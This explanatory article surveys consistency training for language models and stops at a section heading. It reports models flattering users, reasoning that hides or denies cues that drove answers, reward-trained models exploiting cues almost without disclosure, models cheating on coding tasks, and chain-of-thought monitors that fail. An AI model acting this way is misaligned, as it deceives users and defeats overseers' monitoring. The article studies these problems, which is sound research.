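# Can training for consistency make language models explain themselves and correct their own errors reliably?

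## What is training for consistency across responses, and what is claimed for it?

Consistency training is a family of methods for training language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other AI assistants. Most training scores each response separately, but these methods score two or more responses to related inputs together and reward the model when the responses fit together in a required way. The model may be required to give the same answer to two wordings of one question. It may also be required to describe its own behavior accurately, so that its account of how it handles medical questions matches how it does handle them.

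The technique has roots in earlier work that trained image networks to respond alike to a picture and a rotated copy of it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues describe this history and apply the technique to chatbots in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Pres, Li and colleagues argue more broadly in *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that many familiar faults of language models come from scoring responses one at a time. They think training on the relations between responses could also give models new abilities to explain their own behaviour and correct their own mistakes.

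### Scoring one response at a time

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and builds its response by drawing one token at a time. Developers first train it to continue a very large amount of text. After this stage, the model writes fluently but is not much use as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts a large model at this stage with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and the model gives the right name, then continues with unrelated facts and fragments of web pages.

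Later stages of training, called post-training, turn the model into one that answers questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce ideal responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training then makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The reward may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct.

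Pres and colleagues set the two objectives side by side. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Imitation maximises

Σ log p(y | x), summed over example pairs (x, y),

and reward training maximises

Σ E[reward(x, ŷ)], summed over prompts x,

where ŷ is a response that the model itself produces and E is the average over such responses. Every term in either sum contains exactly one prompt.

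Reward training involves a limited kind of comparison between responses. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts the same prompt several times and the trainer grades each attempt against the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works through a maths question with four attempts that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the update reinforces the two correct attempts and suppresses the other two. GRPO compares only attempts at the same prompt, so it doesn't take into account how the model answers when a different user asks the same question.

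Rating responses one at a time can miss sycophancy, a model's habit of shifting its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. The March 2026 preprint by Pres and colleagues opens with two conversations about the flavouring MSG. One user suggests that MSG is safe, and the model agrees that it is totally safe. Another suggests that MSG is harmful, and the model agrees again and advises against eating too much. A rater who saw either conversation alone might well give it the top score, but the two together show that the model's answer follows the user's opinion. In the corrected pair, the model tells the first user that too much MSG is still not good, and tells the second that research shows it is safe. The corrected answers still differ in wording and emphasis, so any measure of consistency has to compare their content.

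Scoring responses one at a time can catch this fault. A rater who knew the facts about MSG would mark down the bad answer without seeing the other one. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and reinforced their doubts and anger, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The tests before launch had mostly looked good, and trial users liked the model. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened a main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. So an ordinary reward can limit the fault if its designers get the balance right. Comparing pairs helps most where nobody has a trustworthy answer key, because a contradiction is visible without one.

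Pres and colleagues also grant that ordinary training might produce consistency at sufficient scale. But the training data would have to cover enough of the related cases, and they think the supply of public text is close to its limit.

### The consistency function

Their alternative starts from two related inputs, x₁ and x₂: paraphrases, say, or one request from two users with opposite opinions. The model responds to each separately, giving y₁ and y₂. A consistency function, written φ, takes all four and returns a number that is higher the better the responses fit together. In the simplest version φ is 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. Training then tries to make the average

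E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

as large as possible, with each response drawn independently from the model. The expression extends to any number of inputs.

Many such functions follow an if-then rule: if the inputs stand in relation R, the outputs must stand in relation S. For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different preferences, and S holds when the two answers mean the same. Inputs not related by R pass automatically. In some domains, a short program can check the rule. In others, the check is done by people or by another language model whose prompt describes the relation.

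Suppose, as an invented example, that a model calls MSG safe 90% of the time when the user hopes it is safe and 20% of the time when the user fears it is not. Two answers drawn independently, one under each condition, agree with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the average φ is −0.74. Now suppose training removes all influence of the user's opinion, and the model says "safe" 60% of the time either way. The answers agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and the average φ rises to −0.48, still well below 0. It reaches 0 only if the model gives the same answer every time. Training with a φ of this kind therefore rewards settled answers as well as impartial ones, regardless of which answer the model settles on.

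Irpan and colleagues first record a model's answer to a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is. They then add a cue, which is text that may sway the model, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where answer A is 5. They train the model to give its original answer to the prompt with the cue. The original answer serves as the target response, so nobody has to write one.

Agreement is only one possible relation. Another is equivariance, in which a change in the input calls for a matching change in the output. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that has learned the statement "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan". It should then mark as false any statement that contradicts this, such as the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. A model that does so scores 0, which means it is fully consistent. The example illustrates how a new fact should spread through a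 model's other answers. But the learned statement is untrue, since four emperors have followed Meiji, so the example also shows, presumably by accident, that a model can satisfy φ by accepting a falsehood and all its proper consequences.

In consistency training, self-consistency means agreement among a model's responses across different inputs. The term also has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used it for a method of getting better answers from an already trained model by sampling many chains of reasoning for one question and taking the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, this raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method involves no further training and compares only responses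 to the same question.

### Three ways to impose it

Let θ be the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let L(θ) be an ordinary training objective of the kind described above, where higher values are better. Pres and colleagues list three ways to add consistency to this objective.

The strictest option is to maximise L(θ) subject to the hard constraint that the average φ is exactly 0, which only perfectly consistent models satisfy. Standard training adjusts a model in small steps and cannot easily enforce an absolute rule, so in practice the system enforces the constraint at the time of use, by generating candidate outputs and discarding those that violate it.

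A milder way is to add a penalty for inconsistency:

maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ].

The number λ sets the relative weight of consistency and the ordinary objective. Because φ returns a score, reinforcement learning can use it directly as a reward.

The last option is a projection, which statisticians know as posterior regularisation. Among all the ways of distributing probability over responses that do satisfy φ, find the one closest to the model's present distribution, and move the model towards it:

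maximise L(θ) − min KL(q ‖ p), the minimum running over consistent distributions q.

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The paper prints a plus sign before this term, which would reward distance, but its explanation makes clear that the aim is closeness. In practice, the method is simply to generate responses, keep the consistent ones, and fine-tune the model on those. Most existing work of this type stops after one round.

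All three keep L(θ) because a model can easily be consistent without being useful. A model that answered "it depends" to every question would never contradict itself. The authors' main worry about optimisation is that it will produce such degenerate solutions, particularly models that become too cautious ever to contradict themselves. They suggest either training for consistency jointly with objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or adding it afterwards while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. Neither approach settles how much usefulness to give up for a given gain in consistency. The authors say it is an open empirical question when consistency brings robustness and when it brings rigidity.

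### Statements about oneself

The examples so far pair responses to object-level questions (ordinary tasks and requests), and neither response is about the other. Pres and colleagues distinguish a newer class in which one input is a meta-level question, a question about how the model behaves on object-level questions. The model's reply is a self-explanation, and φ checks it against a set of the model's actual responses.

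Self-explanations vary in what they describe. A model may state that it would refuse one request but not another, or that it gets about 70% of maths questions right. It may also describe which part of its network retrieves a fact, or how a round of fine-tuning changed it. Most of these claims can be checked without an answer key, but checking the 70% figure requires knowing which answers were right, and the authors note that the model can't supply this itself.

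When a model's statement about itself disagrees with its behaviour, training can change either one. Suppose a model states that it never gives doses for prescription drugs, and then gives one. Explanation training changes the statement, so that the model reports that it does give doses, perhaps under certain conditions. Behaviour training instead makes the model stop giving them. The two names come from *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that tries both methods. The position paper calls them self-description and self-alignment.

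A consistency function gives the same score whether training changes the explanation to match the behaviour or the behaviour to match the explanation, so a person has to decide which to trust. Changing the explanation makes a bad habit visible but leaves it in place. Changing the behaviour can remove the habit, but only if the principle the model stated was a good one.

### The claim

On their project page, Pres and colleagues write that the framework opens the door to models that can "reliably explain their own behavior and fix their own errors". *Position* itself is more cautious. Its abstract on the conference's website describes new properties that "could be achieved" by optimising for consistency. In the closing section, Pres and colleagues write that they want to target particular, structured inconsistencies and do not want perfectly consistent models. They hope that consistency will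 spread beyond the relations used in training, much as a model that has learned to follow some instructions goes on to follow others.

This position paper reports no experiments of its own. Its eight case studies show how to write down a φ for topics such as sycophancy, calibration and attacks on one's own safeguards, and cite earlier work that optimised something similar. They establish that the framework can express these goals, but not that training achieves them.

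The authors hypothesize that self-explanation and error correction help each other, because a well-behaved model is easier to describe, and a model that can describe its failures accurately gives its trainers something to correct. One example is their idea of self-red-teaming, in which the model proposes a prompt that would make it break one of its own rules, and the trainers run that prompt on the same model. If the model does break the rule, the trainers have found a real weakness and can add the prompt to the training data to teach the model to refuse it.

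This is persuasive when something tests the diagnosis, as running the prompt does, but weaker when the model's own judgment is the only check. In another case study, a model grades its own summaries and then learns to earn higher grades, which works only if judging a summary is easier than writing a good one. A model with a mistaken idea of a good summary would learn to write summaries that fit that idea.

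Pres and colleagues also address the objection that their framework only moves the difficulty elsewhere, since developers must now specify φ and collect the right sets of related inputs instead of specifying good behaviour. They reply that the new task is easier, because noticing that two answers about MSG conflict takes less work than writing the right answer. They add that current language models can do much of this checking and can also propose the related inputs.

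The reply is sound about checking, but choosing what to check is harder. Someone has to decide that a user's opinion of MSG should not affect the answer but a user's allergy should. The authors face this problem in an appendix on serving groups with different values, where answers should vary between groups for some prompts but not others. Their φ needs an extra function to distinguish these prompts, and they say only that they believe current models could supply it. So part of the difficulty does move to choosing what to check. A separate appendix addresses safety concerns, including that a model could be consistent and still deceptive.

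### What would have to be true

The claim bundles together several things that can come apart, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A model's explanation of its answer should help people predict its behaviour. Researchers usually test this with counterfactuals, changed versions of an input that reveal what a response depended on. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect another "yes" for penguins. If the model answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation was a poor guide to its behaviour. The paper defines an explanation's precision as the share of such predictions that come true. The broader property is simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs.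 Because a forecaster may do well without any explanation, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the forecaster guess twice, first from the original question and answer alone and then with the explanation added, and credits the explanation only with the improvement.

The explanations should also stay accurate as the model changes. Explanation training fits a model's statements to its behaviour at one point in time, but developers keep changing their models afterwards. A statement that was accurate before an update may be wrong after it, unless whatever produces the statement changes along with the behaviour. Statements may also be wrong on topics and types of question that never came up in training, where the comparison with instruction-following is so far only an analogy.

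Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the definition that most later work adopts, in which a faithful explanation accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, while a plausible one only has to convince people. The paper gives the example of a judge who relies on a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, for whom a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

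Researchers disagree about how faithfulness relates to prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, as Chen and colleagues do. Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that tests comparing outputs measure only whether the outputs agree. Agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the computations that produce an answer and its explanation may share little or nothing inside the network. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, Parcalabescu and Frank's view is the better one. It applies directly to consistency training, which typically bases its reward on a comparison of outputs. The problem remains open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes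 that every current measure is a proxy and that the verdicts can change with the task and the model.

Researchers can study a model's self-descriptions without examining its internals by testing whether it has privileged access. A model has privileged access if it can describe itself more accurately than an outside model with the same data and resources can. An outside model given thousands of the first model's replies might predict its refusals quite well. If the first model's own account is no more accurate, it may still be useful to an auditor, but nothing suggests that it draws on inside knowledge.

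Finally, consistency training should reduce errors. φ does not guarantee this, since two identical wrong answers agree perfectly. Pres and colleagues say that their approach constrains behaviour a model can already produce and need not teach it anything new, and Irpan and colleagues say much the same of theirs. The training therefore needs few resources, but it is also limited in what it can repair. If a model answers correctly when asked plainly but wrongly when a user pressures it, consistency training can teach it to give the correct answer in both cases, but not if the model is wrong both times. Intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises an answer with no outside signal that the answer was wrong, is harder. Researchers need an answer key to check whether either kind of correction has happened, even if the training didn't use one.

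## How well do models explain their own behaviour without this training?

Language models without this training already give reasons for their answers when asked, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Consistency training is only worthwhile if it improves on these explanations. Most of the evidence about their accuracy concerns the written reasoning, known as chain of thought, which AI companies also read to catch misbehaviour. This reasoning often leaves out things that changed the answer.

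### The cue test

Researchers usually test how well models explain their own behaviour by adding a cue that could influence the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researcher then picks one of the wrong options at random and asks the question again with a cue that points to that option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it is correct. If the model switches to that option, the cue counts as having influenced it. For those cases only, a judge model reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the cue.

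Suppose a model faces 100 cued questions, switches to the cued option on 30 of them, and acknowledges the cue in 12 of those 30. Its acknowledgement rate is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, even if the model openly considered the professor's view and rejected it.

A low rate is strong evidence of omission, but a high rate is weaker evidence that the reasoning is complete, because reasoning that mentions the professor may still leave out influences that nobody planted. The test also relies on a single pair of runs to detect influence, so a model that is almost evenly split between two options may sometimes switch by chance and be counted as influenced.

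Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, they added biases to the prompts for hard reasoning tasks, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the position of the answers followed a pattern. The biases systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned the biases.

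Those models came before today's reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of cue on questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Rewarding correct final answers raised disclosure rates modestly and then stopped helping. When a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit cues for reward, it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

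Some models give false explanations as well as incomplete ones. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, even though their answers demonstrably followed one.

### Newer models

Young repeated the Anthropic experiment on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, most of them released by early 2026. Using 498 questions and six kinds of cue, Young found 10,276 usable cases in which a text cue changed the answer. The models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

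The kind of cue and the scoring method both greatly affected the results. Young scored every case in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The second searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unmatched cases to a panel of three judge models.

| What the cue told the model | Changed answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
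|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor cue. A model can write that a professor favours B, work through the chemistry, and arrive at B as if independently. The keyword search passes that reasoning, while a judge looking for dependence on the cue should fail it. Dependence is the right thing to look for in an explanation, but identifying it takes judgement, and Young checked neither method against human labels. The true rate for this cue could be far from 54%.

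Models least often acknowledged the cue that made a claim about their own earlier answer. This cue pressures a model to stay consistent with itself, and it can lead the model to a wrong answer without any sign of the cue's influence in its reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's, but the difference probably doesn't reflect a large improvement. Young's cues were more explicit. Anthropic hinted at the grader's answer with a snippet of code, while Young described the grading system in plain English. Young's judge also applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model between the two studies. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise finds that faithfulness varies with where and how the prompt delivers a cue. Comparisons within Young's study are more reliable because every model faced the same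 test. DeepSeek's newer model beat R1 by 15 points, and Qwen3.5-27B beat its predecessor QwQ-32B by 12. Two pairs are limited evidence, but they suggest that some developers' models have become more open about cues without the kind of training that Pres and colleagues propose.

Most users read only the final answer, which mentions the cue far less often than the reasoning does. By a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that models almost never mention the cue in the answer but not in the reasoning. The prompt asked models only to select an option, so an answer of just "B" omits the cue without giving a false explanation. Young's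 conclusion that models suppress what they have recognised therefore goes too far.

### Why useful reasoning can still be incomplete

Written reasoning clearly helps models solve hard problems, and Emmons and colleagues drew on this in 2025 to defend it as an explanation. They argued that the failures come from questions on which the model did not need to reason, so it had in effect already settled on its answer and the text was a rationalisation. When a model cannot reach the answer without writing out steps, the steps should show how it got there.

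Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with problems hard enough to need the reasoning. In one task the model reads a patient's record and chooses among several thyroid diagnoses. The team counts reasoning as necessary if the model gives the diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it has to answer at once. They then remove one attribute from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compare

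R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ is how often the model reaches the correct diagnosis with the attribute present and p₀ is how often it does so without it. Suppose the rates are 50% and 40%. Then R is 0.2, and at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses depended on the patient's sex. If only 5% of the reasoning texts say that sex played a part, the explanations fall well short. Because R uses rates over many samples, chance switches matter less than in the simple cue test, though it can't identify which particular diagnoses the attribute influenced.

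In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that needed reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Four models from the Qwen and Gemma families showed failures of this kind.

Their explanation is that a model produces each token with one pass through its network, and whatever it computes in that pass can affect the next token without appearing as text. For example, a model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, because that takes several steps, but it can then take account of the patient's age in a single pass, without writing about it.

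A patient's sex can be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, so these omissions are not signs of misconduct. But a doctor reading the reasoning would not see everything the diagnosis was based on. The result also depends on the authors' stated assumption that any attribute with a sizeable effect is important enough to mention.

Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become reliable when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on the thing a reader wants to know about. This would fit an earlier finding they cite, that monitors reading the reasoning were very good at catching models that cheated on programming tasks. Elaborate cheating requires planning that a bias towards one diagnosis does not. If they are right, written reasoning is a better guide to what a model is planning than to what influenced it, which makes it a weaker guide to sycophancy.

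The length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to its completeness. Young found no consistent relation between length and acknowledgement across the 12 models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times before writing each token. When the researchers increased the number of loops from four to eight, changes in how well a monitor could read the models were not significantly related to changes in how much the models wrote.

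Models are also getting better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity after their first stage of training reason better when they write nothing down, and some architecture changes also help. Separately, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading labs to publish their own figures.

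As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, baselines from older models become weaker evidence. A cue test from 2025, for example, measured how much a model disclosed when it relied more on written reasoning. Because transcripts record less of the reasoning as this shift continues, explanations that researchers can check against behaviour become more valuable.

### Claims about traits and principles

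Besides explaining single answers, a model can describe itself in general terms, as cautious, say, or as unlikely to give way under pressure.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality and self-control, then tested the models on tasks adapted from psychology experiments. To measure sycophancy, for instance, they had a model judge a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again preceded by a user's contrary opinion, and recorded whether it changed its verdict. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but only one, Qwen-235B at 82%, was clearly above chance.

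Telling a model to adopt an agreeable persona strongly raised its agreeableness on the questionnaire. Its sycophancy in the dilemmas hardly moved.

These results show that a personality questionnaire predicts a model's behaviour poorly. They are weaker evidence that models misdescribe themselves, because the expected links between traits and behaviour come from research on people. A model could be agreeable in manner and still stick to its verdict on a dilemma, in which case its questionnaire answers would be accurate. A more direct test would ask the model whether it would change its verdict if a user disagreed, and then have a user disagree.

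*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test, although its principles come from the developers, not the models. It uses the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish on how their models should behave and, for Google, the rules written for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. For each principle, a language model wrote test prompts, and the audit used 20 of them. Each developer's model answered the prompts and then judged whether its own answers complied. Average compliance was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

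A developer's model thus broke the developer's principles in roughly a fifth to a third of the tests, by the model's own judgement. Everyday use would probably produce fewer breaches, because the team chose prompts to draw out both good and bad responses. Some of the recorded breaches also resulted from how the principles were worded. For example, OpenAI's document asked for generic safety advice in an emergency, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues think these responses followed the spirit of the principle. Behaviour training that rewarded following its literal wording would have taught the models to give worse help.

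### Matching the words behind an answer and its explanation

All these tests look at what a model writes. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) instead compared the words in a question that led to the model's answer with the words that led to its later explanation. They also trained models to bring the two closer, an early method related to explanation training.

To find the influential words they mostly used a method called LIME. It blanks out random sets of words in the question, 500 times over, and estimates from the changes in probability how much each word contributed to a given output. The team ranked the words by their contribution to the answer, ranked them again by their contribution to the explanation, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

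ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of word i. A value of 1 means that both rankings are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In one example the model chose "windy", mainly because of that word and "sails". An explanation about wind filling sails scored 0.25, and another that dwelt on calm seas scored 0.08.

Earlier work compared the contributions by cosine similarity, which barely separated good explanations from bad. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of common-sense questions, the worst and best of five explanations averaged 0.077 and 0.087 by cosine similarity, but 0.05 and 0.32 by rank correlation. The wider spread gives training a clearer difference between explanations to learn from, although a noisy measure would also produce a wide spread.

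The team then showed each model pairs of its own explanations and trained it to prefer the one with the higher rank correlation. An earlier version of the paper gives the size of the effect. The 8-billion-parameter model's average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.202 on the common-sense questions and from 0.120 to 0.150 on easy science questions. A 3-billion-parameter model improved much less. The larger model also improved on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Its average rose from 0.195 to about 0.217 on questions about everyday situations, and from 0.118 to between 0.136 and 0.139 on harder science questions. Accuracy did not fall. Training the model to imitate the better explanations worked much less well.

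The gains are real but small, and the scores remain low. All four sets are multiple-choice, so they differ in topic and difficulty but not in the kind of task. Before training, correct and incorrect answers had almost equal scores, so a well-matched explanation does not indicate that the answer is right. The measure also leaves out the content of the explanation. An explanation can draw on the same words in the question as the answer does and still give a misleading account of that answer.

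The most serious limit appeared when Admoni and colleagues used a second method, based on the network's gradients, to find the influential words. On the common-sense questions, the larger model's average before training was 0.42 by this method and 0.18 by LIME. Training that improved the match under one method did not improve it under the other. So the models had learned to match one estimate of what drove their answers, and the estimates disagree. Checking a model's statements against its behaviour avoids choosing between estimates, but it can only test what shows in the behaviour.

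## Can a model be trained so that what it says about itself matches what it does?

The most direct test of the claim is Self-CTRL, which Pres and colleagues published in June 2026. It rewards a model when the model's description of its own behaviour matches its response to a request. Pres and colleagues tried this on one task where a formula can grade the description exactly and another where grading takes judgement. The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

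### How the training works

Each training example pairs a meta-level question with an object-level one. The meta-level question might be about how the model handles requests that involve discrimination, and the object-level question might be a request to argue that readers should ignore non-Western thinkers. The model answers the two in separate conversations, so it can't see one answer while writing the other. If both came in one conversation, the model could state a rule and then follow it for a few lines, and we would learn little about how it treats a user who never asked for the rule.

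Write m for the meta-level question, e for the explanation, x for the request and y for the response. Training lowers the loss

L = −E[φ(e, y)],

where the model draws e and y independently. The trainer cannot differentiate through a judge's verdict, so it uses a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that needs only the score. The gradient of the loss is

−E[(∇ log p(y | x) + ∇ log p(e | m)) · φ(e, y)].

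One term changes how likely the model is to give that response, and the other changes how likely it is to give that explanation. The same score multiplies both, and the designers choose which side should give way by setting a weight λ:

L = λ · L_behaviour + (1 − λ) · L_explanation,

where each part keeps only its own gradient term. Setting λ to 0 gives explanation training, setting it to 1 gives behaviour training, and 0.5 mixes them equally.

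The reward works much as in GRPO. To train explanations, the model writes a group of candidates (eight in the refusal experiment, ten in the coin experiment) and the trainer scores each one against a single reference response. Candidates that score above the group's average become more likely. To train behaviour, the trainer instead scores a group of responses against one reference explanation.

The current model generates the reference, which avoids the stale labels that can arise with the fixed training data studied in *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026). But the reference is normally the model's single most probable output. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten, the reference will usually be a refusal, and mentioning the tenth case doesn't raise an explanation's score. Pres and colleagues note that scoring every explanation against every response would better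 capture the full range of behaviour.

### Coins with hidden biases

For the first task, the team taught the model to imitate 100 named coins, each with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. When the team asked for 100 flips of a coin, the model wrote a string of H's and T's. For the meta-level question, the team asked the model for a short Python function that returns the coin's probabilities, and took the number in that function as the model's stated bias.

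This first round of training included both flips and the correct function for 50 of the coins, and only flips for the other 50. Self-CTRL then trained the model's explanations on 40 of the flips-only coins (the experimental coins), and the team held out the other ten for testing.

The consistency function is the log-likelihood of the model's own flips under its stated bias. With h heads, t tails and a stated probability of heads p, it is

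φ = [h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t).

Suppose the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips. Before dividing by 100, a stated bias of 0.7 scores 70 log 0.7 + 30 log 0.3, or about −61.1. A stated bias of 0.5 scores −69.3, and 0.9 scores −76.5. The stated bias that scores highest is always the share of heads the model produced, so the trainer doesn't need to know the coin's true bias.

The formula therefore penalizes exaggeration as well as hedging. Models exaggerated in an earlier version of the task, in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024). They learned from the flips that a coin was biased but overstated the bias, giving a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads a probability above 0.9.

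A model could also raise its score by changing its flips to match its statements. To discourage this, Pres and colleagues added a penalty that kept the flips close to those the model produced before this stage.

They measured success with

R² = 1 − Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

where p̂ᵢ is the stated bias of coin i, pᵢ is the bias it should match and p̄ is the average of those target biases. A perfect set of statements scores 1. Giving the average bias for every coin scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

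On the experimental coins, R² against the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65, and R² against the true biases rose from −0.40 to 0.60. The held-out coins are a harder test because training never rewarded the model for describing them. On those, R² against the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

For comparison, the team trained an "oracle" model on the correct functions for all 90 coins outside the held-out set. On the held-out coins, the oracle scored 0.62 against its own flips, slightly below Self-CTRL, and 0.69 against the true biases, compared with 0.63 for Self-CTRL. So rewarding agreement with the model's own flips taught it to describe new coins about as well as training it on the right answers for the other coins.

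Training on the right answers still worked much better for the coins they covered, where the oracle scored 1.00 against the true biases. The descriptions of new coins are also rough. The held-out biases are evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, so an R² of 0.64 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 22 before training. With only ten held-out coins and one random seed, the small differences between Self-CTRL and the oracle mean little. The improvement over the starting model is more convincing because it appears on both sets of coins.

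### Rules about refusing requests

The second task concerns when a model refuses. Models without consistency training can often predict whether they will refuse a given request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models for such predictions and then sent the same requests in fresh conversations. Accuracy ranged from 80% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On borderline requests, which a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

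Stating a general rule accurately is harder. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared four models' stated policies on 45 categories of harm with their responses to harmful prompts. On average, behaviour matched the stated policy in 25% of the tests for Llama-3.3-70B, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 55% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for o4-mini, though o4-mini gave no testable policy for 29% of the categories. In most breaches, a model claimed to refuse all requests of a certain kind and then complied with one. Rewording accounted for much of the mismatch, with GPT-4.1 refusing 67% of the original prompts but only 23% of the reworded ones.

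Pres and colleagues drew their requests from SpecEval, the audit of developers' published principles, and grouped 46 of its principles into ten categories, such as privacy and existential risk. For each category, the model writes two or three sentences on what it will not generate, what it will generate and under what conditions, a format inspired by Mittal's audit. They trained on 756 requests from eight categories and excluded the other two, hate speech and vulnerable audiences.

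φ uses a Llama model to judge whether a response follows a rule, because no formula can check this for a rule written in ordinary language. The same model is run under eight different sets of instructions. Four tell it to follow a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, and four tell it to reject one. Each time, the model is given the rule, the request and the response, and φ is the average probability of "yes" across the eight runs. The idea is that the eight verdicts should agree when the rule is precise and differ when it is vague.

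The jury's scores rose on new requests from familiar categories and on the two categories left out of training. That is encouraging, but training rewards those same scores, so a model could learn to raise its scores from eight versions of Llama without helping anyone else predict what it will do. The more important tests therefore use a different model as the reader.

### Normalised simulatability gain

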